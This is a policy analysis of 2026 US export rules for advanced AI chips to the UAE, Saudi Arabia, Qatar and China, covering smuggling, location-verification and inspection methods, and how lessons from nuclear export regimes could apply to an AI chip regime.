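On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 (chemical and biological concerns) and D:4 and into A:5, the most favoured group. It published the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Unlike India, which joined A:5 in 2018, the UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral regimes.

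The UAE's move to A:5 would by itself have freed nearly every buyer there from the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS was generally not enforcing it for A:5 countries. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and waived it only for buyers on an approved list. An unlisted Emirati company therefore still needed a licence for chips that an Indian company could buy without one, even though both countries were in A:5.

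The rule also lets some buyers use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which covers many military, satellite and industrial goods.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
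| G42 and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence, which BIS intends to review favourably | No |
| State-owned corporations and other companies | Licence | No |

BIS set no limit on how many chips a listed buyer may receive. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, although dealers in between need not be. G42 can therefore order through an unlisted distributor, but the distributor needs a licence to deliver the chips to an unlisted Emirati company. Listed buyers must still obey BIS's separate restrictions on particular uses and users.

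Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

BIS does not directly explain why it kept the licence requirement for everyone else, but it describes the UAE as a global logistics hub and notes that smuggling networks could exploit the country's transport links and new status. A list of vetted buyers is a sensible precaution against smuggling.

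### Two Emirati companies that must become American

The approvals for G42 and its cloud computing business, Core42, are temporary. BIS wants both to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. If they do not, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Under a note to the list, both approvals expire automatically on that date unless BIS issues a further notice, so BIS may have to act even if both companies meet the deadline.

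The rule does not define "US company". The eight American firms qualify because they have their headquarters in the United States, so moving G42's headquarters might be enough for it to qualify. BIS could also require American ownership or a new corporate structure. A new headquarters would bring the parent company more firmly under American law, but the same Emirati shareholders could still control it and the chips would still be in the UAE.

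### Why BIS favoured the UAE

BIS begins its explanation by saying that the UAE has worked with the United States against Iran and its allies for decades and "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The United States had also made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024.

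The other stated reasons are commercial. The UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The rule does not make access depend on further investment.

BIS calls the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling trade in military equipment, missile technology and other sensitive goods. It keeps an export control officer in the country and works with the Emirati authorities to monitor shipments. But BIS gives no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions, so readers cannot judge how well the UAE enforces its controls. BIS evidently did not want to rely on those controls alone, because it kept the licence requirement for some buyers.

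The rule also covers goods unrelated to AI. For example, exporters can now temporarily send a drone that falls under missile controls to an Emirati arms fair without an individual licence. BIS also lifted some restrictions on Americans who work on missile systems in the UAE. It expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but a single application can cover thousands of chips.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

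The Commerce Department's statement of November 2025 appears to contain the only official terms for Saudi Arabia. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, was allowed up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, the same limit as G42. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department said BIS would monitor them.

Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered about 6 per cent of them. In October 2026, Humain added 84 megawatts of computing capacity to its deal with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

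Qatar's deal came a year later and was much larger. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The operators must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are.

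The 2025 Saudi and Emirati approvals limited computing power, because the department expressed them as a number of GB300s or their equivalent. The Qatari announcement gives only a number of chips. If Nvidia's 2028 chips are several times as powerful as the GB300, Qatar's allowance will provide several times as much computing power, unless the unpublished terms prevent this. Even if QAI bought only GB300s, it would get nearly eight times the computing power of a national allocation under the Diffusion Rule.

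The department expects exports worth "tens of billions of dollars". At the price Business Recorder estimated for the 2025 approvals, 300,000 chips would cost about $8.6 billion, so the department may be expecting more expensive chips or counting the rest of the equipment.

Some large chip purchases in the region do not result from such an agreement. A week after the Qatar announcement, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its AI processors in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The Israeli figure is Nvidia's account of its partners' plans, whereas the Qatari figure is a limit on what the US government will approve.

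### China's special terms

In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed this decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

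After a summit with President Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption that it would refuse such sales with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this review to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, but the newer GB300 that the Gulf companies can buy is not.

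The exporter must also certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer, or use factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for American users;
- its total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States;
- the buyer will check its customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely;
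- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A laboratory may test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, but the test does not show who will use them in China.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny requests to ship the same chips to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, which charges a 25 per cent tariff on arrival, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The tariff is probably safer legally than taking a share of export revenue, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

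### How many chips reached China?

BIS does not normally publish its licensing decisions, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to release some of them. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the Republican Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

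The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) adds that all four are on a Pentagon list of companies allegedly linked to the Chinese military. The list does not itself prohibit exports to them.

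Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres than were approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the released records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sent its first H200s by late August but still forecast no data centre revenue from China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

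China had been restricting imports of the H200 to make its companies less dependent on American technology. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because the government would not approve large-scale imports.

Roughly 100,000 chips may have reached their buyers, or 11 per cent of the number BIS had approved by May. This estimate assumes that ten companies each received 10,000 chips, in which case Nvidia's $2.4 billion in reported sales would mean a plausible price of $24,000 a chip. Those sales cannot include all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because the price would then be no more than $4,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the report overstated their number.

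### What the public can check

Outsiders know most about the rules for China and the UAE, because BIS published them as regulations. The Saudi and Qatari terms appear only in short announcements. When the Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain in 2025, officials and others familiar with the decision would not describe the security conditions, according to *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* (Hawkins).

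| Country | Published | Not published | Who checks compliance | How access could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | The July 2026 rule and approved list | Security conditions for G42 in 2025 | BIS, which has an officer in the UAE | G42's and Core42's approvals expire, or BIS removes a buyer |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's limit | Security and reporting conditions | BIS | BIS revokes a licence or refuses new ones |
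| Qatar | Totals, end date and general security duties | Detailed conditions and chip models | BIS | BIS revokes a licence or refuses new ones, or the deal ends after 2028 |
| China | The January 2026 rule and some approvals | Most licences and their conditions | American laboratories test chips, and BIS checks exporters' certificates | BIS refuses licences or Beijing blocks imports |

In all four cases BIS both grants access and checks compliance, and there is no independent inspector to contradict it. It can change these rules without advance notice or public comment. However, none of the published terms gives the United States a right to take back chips already delivered. The threat to withdraw access therefore works mainly on buyers that want the next generation of chips.

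### Do the deals increase American influence?

The main argument for the deals is that countries which build their AI industries on American chips will depend on the United States. The Gulf states seem to depend on Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes their AI plans as a huge bet on the company and thinks the turmoil at Nvidia that November could complicate them. This dependence gives Washington influence, and the demand that G42 become American shows it is willing to use that influence. But American companies that build data centres in the Gulf will also depend on the governments there, which control land, permits and electricity.

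Supporters also argue that if the United States refuses to sell, buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both have a commercial interest in the policy, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

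So far, the evidence from China does not support Huang's argument. When the United States offered H200s, Beijing restricted imports even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. It was protecting its own chipmakers anyway, so American sales could do little to keep the market open. The argument is stronger for the Gulf states, which have no leading chipmaker to protect and could eventually buy from Huawei.

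The direct revenue is easier to measure. If the 25 per cent tariff applied to the full value of the chips Nvidia sold to China that quarter, the US government collected about $600 million. The Gulf deals bring in money mainly through sales by American companies. The Commerce Department also links the approval for Qatar to a wider economic partnership worth "at least $1.2 trillion", but does not explain in its announcement how it reached that figure or how much of it is new investment.

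### Smuggling and computing power abroad

Opponents worry that China will get chips meant for other buyers. Huang has acknowledged that people smuggle chips into China (Arab News, *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China*, 2026). Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the Singapore investigation, reportedly made deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Mast's committee accused Nvidia of asking to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to supply Chinese customers.

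This is good evidence that large-scale diversion is possible, but none of it concerns chips approved for G42, Humain or QAI. Those companies may be less likely to smuggle chips, because they would risk losing future supplies. They could more easily rent computing power to a prohibited customer, which would leave the chips where inspectors expect to find them. The Qatari conditions on remote access and customer checks address this risk, but the details are secret.

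A second concern is that the deals move computing power out of the United States. American companies will operate up to two-thirds of Qatar's chips, and an American customer will use about 60 per cent of the capacity that Humain added in October. Those companies might otherwise have built data centres at home. The China rule requires exporters to show that they are not delaying American orders. BIS published no similar test for the Gulf deals, though it wrote that the UAE's access would not compromise construction in the United States.

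Data centres in the Gulf could also come under attack. BIS favoured the UAE partly because it helped during the strikes on Iran, but expensive American computers may be at risk in a country whose government Iran regards as an enemy.

### Can governments buy their way out of a security rule?

Charging Nvidia a 25 per cent tariff on H200s does not change how much the chips would help the Chinese armed forces. If they would not help, it is hard to see why BIS reviewed applications to export them to China with a presumption of denial until January. The administration can answer that it also limited the chips' performance and number, and that BIS reviews each buyer. Those conditions could reduce the danger, but they would work just as well without the tariff.

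It is harder to tell whether the Gulf states got access in exchange for investment. Military cooperation and good export controls are ordinary reasons to trust a buyer, and BIS cites both for the UAE. But it also cites Emirati investment, which is little evidence that chips will be secure in Abu Dhabi. BIS does not say how much weight it gave each reason.

In November 2026, Qatar got its agreement and Malaysia became subject to a new licence requirement within a week of each other. BIS cited the risk of diversion from Malaysia as the reason for the requirement, but the United States has not published an assessment of Qatar's controls. Malaysia therefore cannot tell whether Qatar was the safer destination or had more to offer in return.

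## Which lessons carry over to agreements on AI?

India's nuclear exemption let suppliers sell to India on condition that inspectors could track the goods. An agreement on AI could set the same condition only if inspectors could also track computing power. That depends on whether the supplier provides a chip, computing time on someone else's chip, or the weights of a finished model.

### Chips, computing time and model weights

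| | Counting and inspection | Can the recipient copy it? | Can the supplier cut it off? | When does it lose value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Inspectors can weigh and track it | No, without mines and fuel plants | Future deliveries only | Slowly, so buyers can stockpile it |
| Power reactor | Easy to find and hard to move | Partly, over many years | Fuel and spare parts | After decades |
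| AI chip | Has a serial number but is easy to move | Only with very advanced factories | Future deliveries | Within a few years |
| Remote computing | Only the provider's records show it | No, but customers keep what they make with it | Immediately | As soon as it goes unused |
| Model weights | Nobody can count secret copies | Yes, perfectly | Not once someone has a copy | When better models appear |

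Of the inputs to AI, chips are the most like nuclear goods. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares them to uranium because both are hard to produce and therefore possible to regulate. By his count, each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies.

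Chips are also much harder to stockpile usefully. India wanted enough fuel in reserve to keep its reactors running if supplies were cut off, and uranium stored for ten years would have worked as well as on the day it arrived. A country that hoarded Nvidia's H100s would already be well behind, because one GB300 does the work of nearly four of them. Belfield concludes that withholding new chips would soon leave a company unable to compete with the leading AI developers.

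Stopping chip deliveries would put pressure on a government that broke its promises, but somebody would still have to deal with the chips it already had. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to build a capable system. An old chip can therefore lose most of its commercial value and still become able to train more dangerous models than it could when new.

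Suppliers can withdraw remote access to AI models faster than they can withdraw other controlled technology. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a government centre in Shenzhen, reported in June that the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two AI models. Its 6 July issue reported that the department had withdrawn its export control order on models from Anthropic. A nuclear supplier could not stop and restart a customer's reactor in this way. However, a supplier cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them.

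A dispute like the one over India's uranium could also arise over chips. A country that makes some of its own chips could move civilian work to imported ones and reserve its own for the armed forces. Inspectors who checked only the imported chips would find nothing wrong.

### What location checks and inspections can show

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls depend on officials being able to verify users and uses after a sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls do not give officials any of these abilities.

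Officials could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network can also cause one. GPS is a poor tool for checking location because people can fake the signal and it often does not reach inside data centres, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

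*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. But the method cannot detect diversion before installation, because an uninstalled chip cannot respond to the servers. A smuggler might also take over a landmark server, or use an unusually fast private line to make a chip seem closer than it is.

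Physical inspections can confirm what the timing suggests, although people can fool inspectors too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men filled a facility with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether machines actually run. They also suggest ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This should not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace chips that fail, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056 chips.

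None of these methods shows what a chip is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Auditors can check how much capacity a cloud provider has sold to each customer, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this only moderately effective, and it doesn't show what the customer did with the capacity. Nobody can yet reach a conclusion about an AI chip similar to the IAEA's conclusion that safeguarded uranium has stayed in peaceful use.

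Nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s, partly because they focused on facilities. The IAEA then began to use a broader range of information about each country. An AI inspectorate that visited only approved data centres could also miss a secret programme.

American officials have little capacity for any of this. BIS is short of money and has outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The main semiconductor industry association had called the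 Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the company has since tightened its own restrictions on foreign sales.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a certified third party run the checks to avoid conflicts of interest. The United States ignored this problem in 1976, when it counted a technician working for the seller as a safeguard on China's Cyber 172. CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks advocates have paid too little attention to the checks' weaknesses.

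### Is it better to ask one agency or many governments?

India's nuclear deal took more than three years and needed approval from the IAEA's board, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, and Congress. The UAE waited 14 months between its first announcement with the Trump administration and a BIS rule in its favour. Three years is long enough for the quantities and performance limits in a draft agreement on AI chips to become obsolete before anyone signs it.

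An agency that can grant an exemption quickly can also withdraw it quickly. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months, while India's exemption is still in place. Getting more governments to sign a chip deal would not guarantee that it lasts, as the nuclear agreement with Iran shows. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Iran and six powers concluded the agreement in 2015 and that the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran was still complying at first, according to the IAEA, and the other powers continued to support the deal, but they could not make up for the American sanctions.

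India could turn to other suppliers, but a buyer of advanced AI chips has no comparable alternative. The signatures of other governments would therefore protect the buyer only if those governments could maintain the supply of chips or penalize the United States for stopping it.

Chip deals have also given other governments no formal say. Japan, for example, had no vote on the terms for Qatar or the UAE. The suppliers' vote on India was not fully free, but it forced the sponsor to publish a text, defend it and accept changes. A chip regime could keep some of this scrutiny without taking three years if it separated the political decision from the technical one, as CoCom did with its Green Line for China.

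### Proposals for a common regime

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed to meet agreed standards for regulating AI. A new International AI Agency would help set the standards and check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. A state that fell short could qualify for these exports later by meeting the standards.

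He would build it in four phases. Companies would first record each chip's identity and owner in a registry, which could start with reports from six firms. Auditors would then trace chips through the supply chain. After that, members would require security features in the chips, such as location checks. They would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last phase. The agreement would need only a few producers to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would leave nearly all chip trade unaffected, since it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

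Belfield acknowledges that the plan would encourage smuggling and could look as unfair as the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. He also expects tension with China, which he thinks would probably not belong to the agency. He replies that China already faces export controls, and the agreement would at least give it a way to get them relaxed. This is reasonable in principle, but the members would decide whether China qualified, and they adopted the controls largely because of China.

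His proposal has also become harder to carry out since he published it in 2024. He expected access to chips to persuade countries to join, and named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent the conditions. Both have now obtained chips from Washington without joining. A government that already has a bilateral deal would gain little from a stricter multilateral one unless the United States made future supplies depend on joining.

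Some proposals would give an international body more power than the nuclear regimes have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared list of controlled countries. Exports to those countries would in effect need a licence from an international authority as well as one from the exporting government. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add limits on chip production, as part of a system for halting the training of very powerful models.

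Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and Wassenaar. They conclude that verification is essential. The biological weapons convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a verification plan, partly to protect companies' secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objection to inspectors in their data centres.

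The study also describes an alternative to consensus. The IAEA's board has 35 members. Countries advanced in nuclear technology hold 13 of the seats, and all the agency's members elect the other 22. An AI regime could similarly reserve seats for chip producers and let a large majority grant exemptions. No single government could then block an applicant the way China has blocked India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But countries that control the technology would have to accept that others might outvote them.

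### Country tiers or separate deals?

A supplier state can avoid bargaining with each buyer even without a common regime, by setting its own rules for groups of countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended that the United States keep its three tiers of countries and fix their flaws. It predicted that officials would otherwise face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, and would either approve chip sales in return for illusory concessions or delay exports by accident. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and G42, and it never reached a broader agreement with the UAE.

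Carnegie wanted more allies in the top tier, larger allocations for India and a stated route for middle-tier countries to reach the top tier. It would also have cut the allowance for small orders from about 1,700 H100s per company per year to around 300, because a buyer could order through several shell companies. The new limit would then have doubled every year for three years as chips improved.

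Carnegie warned that controls on known smuggling centres would push smugglers elsewhere in Asia or to Latin America, forcing officials to keep adding countries. That warning has held up well, as the rule of November 2026 named Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia. Tiers would not have stopped smuggling either, but they would have applied the same requirements to similar countries from the start. But one government would still have decided which countries belonged in each tier, and India's place in the middle tier showed how much such a decision can offend a partner.

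### What governments have agreed, and China's own controls

So far, governments have mostly agreed to discuss AI risks rather than to restrict anything. At the first AI safety summit, in 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious harm. Several governments then set up institutes to test AI models and linked them in a network. The United States and China have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they established a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). None of these steps creates a common export rule from which a country could seek an exemption.

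On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and began requiring companies to register certain transfers until the final rules appear. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the commerce ministry's revision as routine and aimed at no particular country.

According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, the draft rules would restrict a model if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten best. The restrictions would cover licensing the technology for use abroad, selling control of it to foreigners, and installing an unpublished model on foreign servers. They would not cover models that a developer had already released openly, or access through apps and websites. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would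 be subject to the rules because it is large and closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but would not be covered because anyone can download it.

Developers can still ask to release or license models abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration process within a week of the proposal. China would let foreigners keep using its models remotely, whereas the United States now restricts some Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Both positions make sense for the supplier, since China wants foreign customers and can serve them while keeping the technology at home, but the United States does not want to serve certain customers at all.

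A Malaysian data centre could need both an American licence to rent enough Nvidia chips to a Chinese developer and a Chinese licence to install that developer's unpublished model. A country that fell out of favour with the United States could still download published Chinese models, so Washington has less leverage over models than over chips.

Rival suppliers can cooperate. Washington and Moscow did so on nuclear exports because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China have less shared interest in controlling AI chips, since China is the main target of American controls. They might still agree on a rule for a narrower danger, such as the use of AI to generate malicious code. China's draft would ban exports of technology for this purpose, and American officials presumably don't want it to spread either.

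### An exemption in outline

Suppose the five producers Belfield names agree to sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states with a certified AI regulator. One applicant has good export controls but no regulator yet, and it wants chips for a civilian computing programme. The members could offer it these terms.

| Clause | Draft terms | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chips with a total processing performance of up to 1.58 billion, equal to 100,000 H100s, for civilian use. No chipmaking equipment. | India's exemption, which treated enrichment and reprocessing separately from reactors |
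| Approved sites | Three listed data centres, open to inspectors who work for neither buyer nor seller. Operators disclose their large customers. | India's list of safeguarded facilities, and the weak Cyber 172 safeguard |
| Reporting | Members notify one another 30 days before a large shipment and report smaller ones every quarter. | CoCom's 30-day notices |
| Suspension | New deliveries stop for 90 days if chips go missing, a site refuses inspectors or an operator serves a banned customer. A two-thirds vote can shorten or extend this. | The automatic cut-off that six members sought for India in 2008 |
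| Expiry | Three years, renewable by a two-thirds vote after a published review | Euratom's temporary exemption from American law |
| Later applicants | Any state that meets the same published criteria can get the same terms. | The 5(k) agreements with cooperating states |

The limit on scope is set in terms of computing power, unlike Qatar's, so that newer chips would not loosen it. The applicant could still move civilian work to the new chips and use any others it had for military purposes. The members could ask it to declare all its large data centres, but a government that cared about military secrecy would probably refuse.

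Inspectors at the three sites could miss an undeclared fourth site. They would also depend on operators to identify customers honestly, and a banned company could rent through an intermediary.

Advance notice would let members question a sale while they could still affect it, which India's exemption does not allow. But it would also reveal to each producer what its competitors were selling, and chipmakers might suspect, as CoCom's members did, that rivals were using security reviews to delay competing sales.

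The suspension clause reverses the default in India's exemption by stopping deliveries first and letting members vote afterwards. But an applicant might reject an automatic cut-off, as India did, and a network fault could make chips falsely appear to be missing. Limiting the pause to 90 days and leaving installed chips alone might make the clause acceptable, but would also weaken the penalty.

An expiry date on an exemption lets members change the terms as chips improve. But investors may not want to build a data centre that will last much longer than its guaranteed supply of chips. Renewal could also become a formality, as it did for Euratom.

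With open criteria, a government such as Malaysia's would know how to qualify. But a sponsor would resist this clause more than any other, because a government that wants to strengthen one country against a rival will not write terms that the rival can meet. Even Carnegie advised Washington not to specify exactly what a country must do to move up a tier.

The United States might reject the whole draft, since it can already make such deals without asking anyone. The other producers could reply that American controls on China depend on their cooperation, particularly over Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment. Carnegie warned that these governments might stop cooperating if Washington restricted their own access to chips. For that argument to work here, they would have to be just as willing to resist over a third country's access. In 2008, Ireland and New Zealand decided that resisting in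 a similar case was not worth it.
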